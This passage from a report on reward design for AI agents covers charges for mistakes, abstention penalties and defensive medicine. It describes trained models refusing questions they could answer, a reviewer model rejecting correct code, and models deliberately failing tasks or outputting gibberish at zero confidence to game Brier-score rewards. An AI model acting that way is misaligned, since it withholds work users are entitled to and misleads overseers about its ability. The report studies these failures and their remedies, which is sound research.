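Risk aversion has a smaller effect. If an owner treats a possible loss of 100 points as if it were 133, the threshold rises to 0.65.

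An agent can also be too cautious because its pay doesn't rise with the benefit to users. Suppose a patch closes a security hole and is worth 40 points to users instead of 10, while a bad attempt still does 40 points of harm. Users would want to see any such patch with more than a 0.25 chance of being good. If the agent still earns 10 points and risks a charge of 100, it withholds any patch with less than a 0.57 chance. The problem is the low payment, and cutting the charge would bring more bad patches of every other kind. The project should instead pay 40 points for security fixes and raise the charge on them to 160 to match.

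### Needless refusals in Abstain-R1

Training experiments show that a model's behavior depends heavily on the penalty for abstaining. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline questions that leave out necessary information, such as a request for the value of *x*² + *y* that never defines *y*. About 70% of the training questions were answerable. On those, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0, −0.5 or −1, depending on the version of the experiment. On the unanswerable questions, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, and the model earned another 0.7 if it correctly identified what was missing.

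| Penalty for "I don't know" on an answerable question | Answerable: right | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Without the penalty, the model refused more than a third of the answerable questions and got fewer of them right than it had before training. When it did answer an answerable question, it was right about 72% of the time with or without a penalty of 1, so the extra refusals had replaced right answers as readily as wrong ones.

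Whether the model without the penalty was excessively cautious depends on how much harm a mistake does. Per 100 questions mixed like the training set, it gave about 8 fewer right answers than the model with a penalty of 1, and about 8 fewer wrong or invented ones. The two models are about equally useful if a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good. If a mistake does four times as much harm, as in the patch example, the model without the penalty is better, even though it refuses needlessly more often. The number of refused questions that turned out to have answers is a useful warning of excessive caution, but it relies on hindsight.

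### Training that ends in constant abstention

Reinforced Hesitation produced models that abstained on everything when the penalty for a mistake was 20. More recent work finds the same outcome at much smaller penalties and explains how it happens.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, call this excessive caution the "abstention trap". They trained two models on factual questions with the three-outcome reward and a penalty of 1, as Wei and colleagues had. With this reward, Llama 3.1 8B got 34.9% of the questions right and abstained on 53.6%. It got 56.3% right when trained only to give right answers. Qwen 2.5 7B got 11.9% right and abstained on 83.0% with the three-outcome reward, and got 37.0% right when trained only to give right answers.

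Agents can become too cautious because the training algorithm compares responses in groups. Early in training, a model that often gets a question wrong produces many groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions, and in these groups abstaining scores highest. The model can therefore learn to abstain before it learns answers it could have learned. Once every response is an abstention, the scores are all equal and learning stops.

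Much of this abstention was justified, however. The reward was right answers minus wrong ones, and by that measure both models scored higher than the versions that always answered. Qwen's score rose from −26 points per 100 questions to about +7.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, give clearer evidence of excessive caution because they checked whether the model still knew the answers when it declined to give them. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average, and tracked its responses to 500 easy questions kept out of training. Within ten training steps, the model's median chance of answering one of these 500 questions fell from practically 100% to below 1%. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.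 All three runs gave the same result.

The hard questions caused the collapse. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from only those questions, the model went on answering the easy ones. To see why, suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 4, and 60% of the questions are hard. The model has a 20% chance of being right on a hard question and a 95% chance on an easy one, so answering earns an average of −3 points on hard questions and 0.75 on easy ones. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which earns an average of 0.3 points across all questions. But if training mostly changes the model's general tendency to answer, the losses on hard questions outweigh the gains on easy ones. The model then stops answering altogether, and its average reward rises from −1.5 to 0, which looks like progress on the developer's chart.

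Getting out again is slow. If *q* is the model's current chance of answering a question and *p* its chance of being right, the push that training gives to its tendency to answer is proportional to

*q*(1 − *q*) × [(1 + λ)*p* − λ]

The part in square brackets is the average reward for answering, which is positive for an easy question. But *q*(1 − *q*) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so the push back towards answering becomes 25 times weaker. Developers usually add a term to the reward that holds a model close to its starting point, but Che and colleagues prove that the same factor multiplies that term, so it weakens too. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model stayed silent for about 6,000 steps before it started answering again.

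These runs used a mixture built so that answering everything would lose points, and the model chose between answering and refusing with its first word. Models that phrase refusals freely may behave differently. Collapse requires that answering everything loses points, which helps to explain why some studies didn't see it. With documents to consult, the Llama model that Wei and colleagues trained without credit for abstaining got 60% of its questions right, so at a penalty of 1 it would earn points by answering them all. Before training, the same Llama model got only 39% right on the questions that Gao and colleagues used, so it would lose points by answering them all. Wei and colleagues also found that abstention fell during training in groups with at least one right answer and rose in groups without any, as this explanation predicts.

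Rewarding abstention as highly as a right answer does not necessarily make a model abstain on everything. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B the same reward for expressing uncertainty as for answering correctly, so the model could have earned full marks by always abstaining. After training, it abstained on 55.2% of a set of obscure factual questions and 27.5% of a set of graduate-level science questions, mainly ones it would have got wrong. When every response in a group is either right or an abstention, all of them earn the same reward, so training favors neither. This is probably why the model kept answering questions it knew.

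Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, offer a rule of thumb for whether a model will keep answering questions. They trained a small model on school mathematics problems, giving it a fixed reward for "I don't know" and a larger one for a right answer. Before training, the model was right on about 70% of the problems it answered. Whenever answering earned more reward on average than abstaining, the model kept answering. When abstaining earned sufficiently more, the model ended up answering at most a fifth of the problems in every run.

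The same researchers found excessive caution in a reviewer. Two models judged whether short Python functions were correct, and received one reward for the verdict "correct" and another for an example that exposed a bug. When the average reward for looking for bugs in a buggy program was about three times the reward for declaring it correct, the trained models accepted only 45% and 52% of the correct programs. When it was twice the reward, they accepted about as many correct programs as before training. Too large a reward for catching faults can therefore make a reviewer reject good work, whatever the charge on the proposer.

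All the models in these experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and nobody has published a comparable test on the strongest models of late 2026.

### Scores that reward giving up

Che and colleagues avoid the collapse by making the model answer every question during training. They train it to be right and to have accurate confidence, and a separate rule then withholds its low-confidence answers. With this method, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%.

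The method fails if the reward covers only the accuracy of the confidence figure. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B with several such rewards. One was the *Brier score*, a standard measure of forecasts. If the model states a confidence *c*, it loses (1 − *c*)² points when its answer is right and *c*² when it is wrong. A model that has a chance *p* of being right does best to state *c* = *p*, which is why forecasters like the score. Its average result is then

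−*p*(1 − *p*)

Under the Brier score, a model that states its confidence accurately loses 0.25 points on average when it has an even chance of being right, and 0.09 when it has a 90% chance. A model that writes gibberish and states a confidence of zero loses nothing, because its answer is certain to be wrong. An honest attempt at a difficult question loses more on average. Trained on the Brier score alone, the model got at most 3 questions in 10,000 right on any test set. The logarithmic score, another standard measure, had the same effect for the same reason.

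Adding a point for a right answer changes the average result to *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which rises with the chance of being right. But if the Brier part counts double, the average is 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half, so the model does better to fail those tasks on purpose.

| Reward | Average score for an honest attempt with a 30% chance | Score for a deliberate failure at zero confidence | Right on medium reading questions | Right on easy questions from an advanced mathematics set |
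|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.30 | 0 | 42.5% | 53.1% |
| Brier score only | −0.21 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Right answers, with the Brier score counted twice | −0.12 | 0 | 23.2% | 0.0% |
| Right answers, with the Brier score counted once | 0.09 | 0 | 41.8% | 51.1% |

On the reading questions, the reward with the double Brier score cut correct answers by 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. The model was giving up more often on hard questions, which a developer could miss by looking only at overall accuracy. The same reward did no visible harm on a third, easier mathematics set.

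Even the reward in the last row gives almost no incentive to raise *p* when it is near zero, because *p*² is nearly flat there. Che and colleagues therefore recommend that a right answer earn more than 1 point, and used 2 in their training. A project that asked coding agents for a confidence figure with each patch would need the same safeguard. If it charged them only for inaccurate figures, an agent would do best by submitting a useless patch and accurately reporting near-zero confidence in it.

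### Defensive medicine

Doctors have faced charges for downstream harm much longer than software agents have. Economists use the term *defensive medicine* for treatment that doctors give mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits and that does little for the patient.

In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, Kessler and McClellan (1996) studied the records of all elderly patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme, who were treated in hospital for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. During those years, some states passed laws that directly reduced what a doctor could lose in court, for example by capping damages. These reforms cut medical spending on the patients by 5% to 9% relative to other states, without any substantial effect on deaths or complications.

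Kessler's later account of the work, in *The Medical Liability System*, puts the extra spending that went with heavier liability at more than $500,000 for each additional heart attack patient who survived a year. States that pass such laws may differ from others in ways that also affect hospital spending. To check for this, the researchers looked at laws that shortened the deadline for suing, which should not affect the treatment of elderly heart patients. They found no effect.

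Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used a sharper comparison. American soldiers on active duty can't sue over treatment in a military hospital, but they can if a civilian hospital treats them. Their families can sue in either case, so comparing the two groups helps separate the effect of the right to sue from other differences between the hospitals. Several military hospitals also closed during the study period, which gave many soldiers the right to sue. Spending on inpatients who couldn't sue was about 5% lower, with no measurable harm to their health. These patients also had 22% less diagnostic testing, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from NBER, the American research organisation that first circulated the study. The summary adds that soldiers are healthier than most patients and that military doctors are more often on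 a salary, so the figures may not apply elsewhere.

Both studies mostly measure extra care, but excessive caution as defined here means withholding work. *The Ecology of Defensive Medicine and Malpractice Litigation* distinguishes "positive" defensive medicine, which adds tests and procedures, from "negative" defensive medicine, which means refusing to perform risky ones. The first resembles a coding agent that runs the same tests ten times, and the second resembles an agent that refuses to edit the billing code.

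There is less evidence about refusals. In a survey of Pennsylvania doctors, over 90% reported some defensive practice, such as avoiding high-risk patients or ordering unnecessary tests or referrals, according to Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits*. But the doctors were describing their own behavior, and the 90% figure doesn't show how many of them avoided patients.

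The direction of the effect can also change with the kind of work. *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* applied the same military comparison to childbirth and found suggestive evidence that doctors performed more caesareans when patients couldn't sue. A charge therefore may not always push an agent towards more checks or less work.

Malpractice charges are also poorly targeted. Kessler cites research in which only one in fifteen patients injured by negligence received compensation, while five-sixths of the cases that led to payment showed no evidence of negligence. Similar error rates would end the patch market, because agents would lose points on good patches. Suppose projects accept 300 patches, of which 30 are bad. They would correctly charge for two of the bad ones and wrongly charge for ten of the 270 good ones. With a detection probability of one in fifteen, the formula gives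 a charge of 750, so each good patch would earn 10 points and lose an average of 28 to wrongful charges.

Doctors keep working under such a system partly because insurance pays the damages. Kessler points out that this insurance doesn't cover the lost time, the unpleasantness or the harm to a doctor's reputation, and that the patient's insurance pays for most of the extra tests. So the doctor avoids these harms by spending other people's money. A coding agent with free computing time and a reputation to protect would be in much the same position. An agent that pays for its own computing has more reason to stop testing once another test is no longer worthwhile.

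### Charging for needless abstention

One remedy is to also charge agents for withholding good patches. If agents are wrongly charged for 5% of accepted good patches, a second charge averaging 4.5 points per withheld good patch would bring the threshold back from 0.73 to 0.57. Someone would have to find the withheld patches, for example by testing the sample described earlier. An agent could also avoid the second charge by never writing the patch.

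This is easier in training, where the right answer is known. Gao and colleagues penalise an abstention as heavily as a mistake if at least one of the model's other attempts at the same question was right, and reward the abstention if none was. At first they apply this rule to only part of the data and reward only right answers on the rest, so that the model can improve before it learns to abstain. With this method, Llama got 42.7% of the questions right and 16.7% wrong, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under the fixed reward.

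That is better if mistakes do about as much harm as right answers do good, but worse if mistakes do four times as much harm. The rule treats a question as answerable after a single lucky success. In a group of eight responses where the other seven are all answers, it favours answering when the chance of being right is above about 0.20, far below the 0.57 of the patch example. *TIAR* (2026) uses a finer scale. Its reward for abstaining is 1 when every attempt at a question fails and falls to 0 when half succeed, which keeps the threshold at one half but encourages abstention more strongly on hopeless questions. For coding agents, the reward would have to reach 0 at the threshold that fits the harm.

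SYLVA lets agents abstain without penalty. This is safer when nobody can tell which tasks an agent could have done, because a charge for abstaining would fall mostly on agents that were right to decline.

### Allowing for mistaken charges

A smaller charge can correct the excess caution that wrongful charges cause, but the agent will then take less care. At an error rate of 5%, a charge of 71 restores the threshold of 0.57. With that charge, the agent gains only 2.7 points by raising a patch's chance of being good from 0.6 to 0.8, while users gain 4.2.

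It is better for the project to keep the charge for mistakes and credit the agent with the average charge per accepted patch. With a charge of 100, the credit would be 5 points, which lowers the threshold from 0.73 to 0.54. A charge of 111 with a credit of 5.6 makes both the threshold and the incentive to take care exactly right. CARP's tolerance for complaints protects honest sellers on the same principle.

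The allowance has to grow with the number of accepted patches. If the project instead forgave the first 15 charges each month, a busy agent that always used up its allowance would still face the full charge for every further patch, and its threshold would stay at 0.73. A small agent that never reached 15 would face no charge at all and could submit anything. The project also needs to know its own error rate, which it can estimate by having an independent reviewer re-examine a few dozen past charges.

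### Feedback instead of a penalty

The last remedy is to tell the agent what went wrong and charge it nothing. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) reports the effects of a penalty and of feedback on AI agents that could help one another with shared code. The penalty cut the share of help that harmed others from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced how often agents helped, from 77.5% of tasks to 70.5%. Feedback on which changes had caused damage cut the harmful share to 20.7%, and agents helped on 87.0% of tasks.

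Feedback suits errors that an agent would have avoided if it had known about them. A mistaken report wastes some of the agent's time but doesn't make good patches unprofitable, so reports can be wrong much more often than a charge of 100 points can. But feedback doesn't change the payoffs, so an agent that gains from risky patches can read the report and keep submitting them. Feedback also has to arrive while the agent can still use it. If a patch fails after three weeks, the project would have to store the report and show it to whichever agent next works on the same code.
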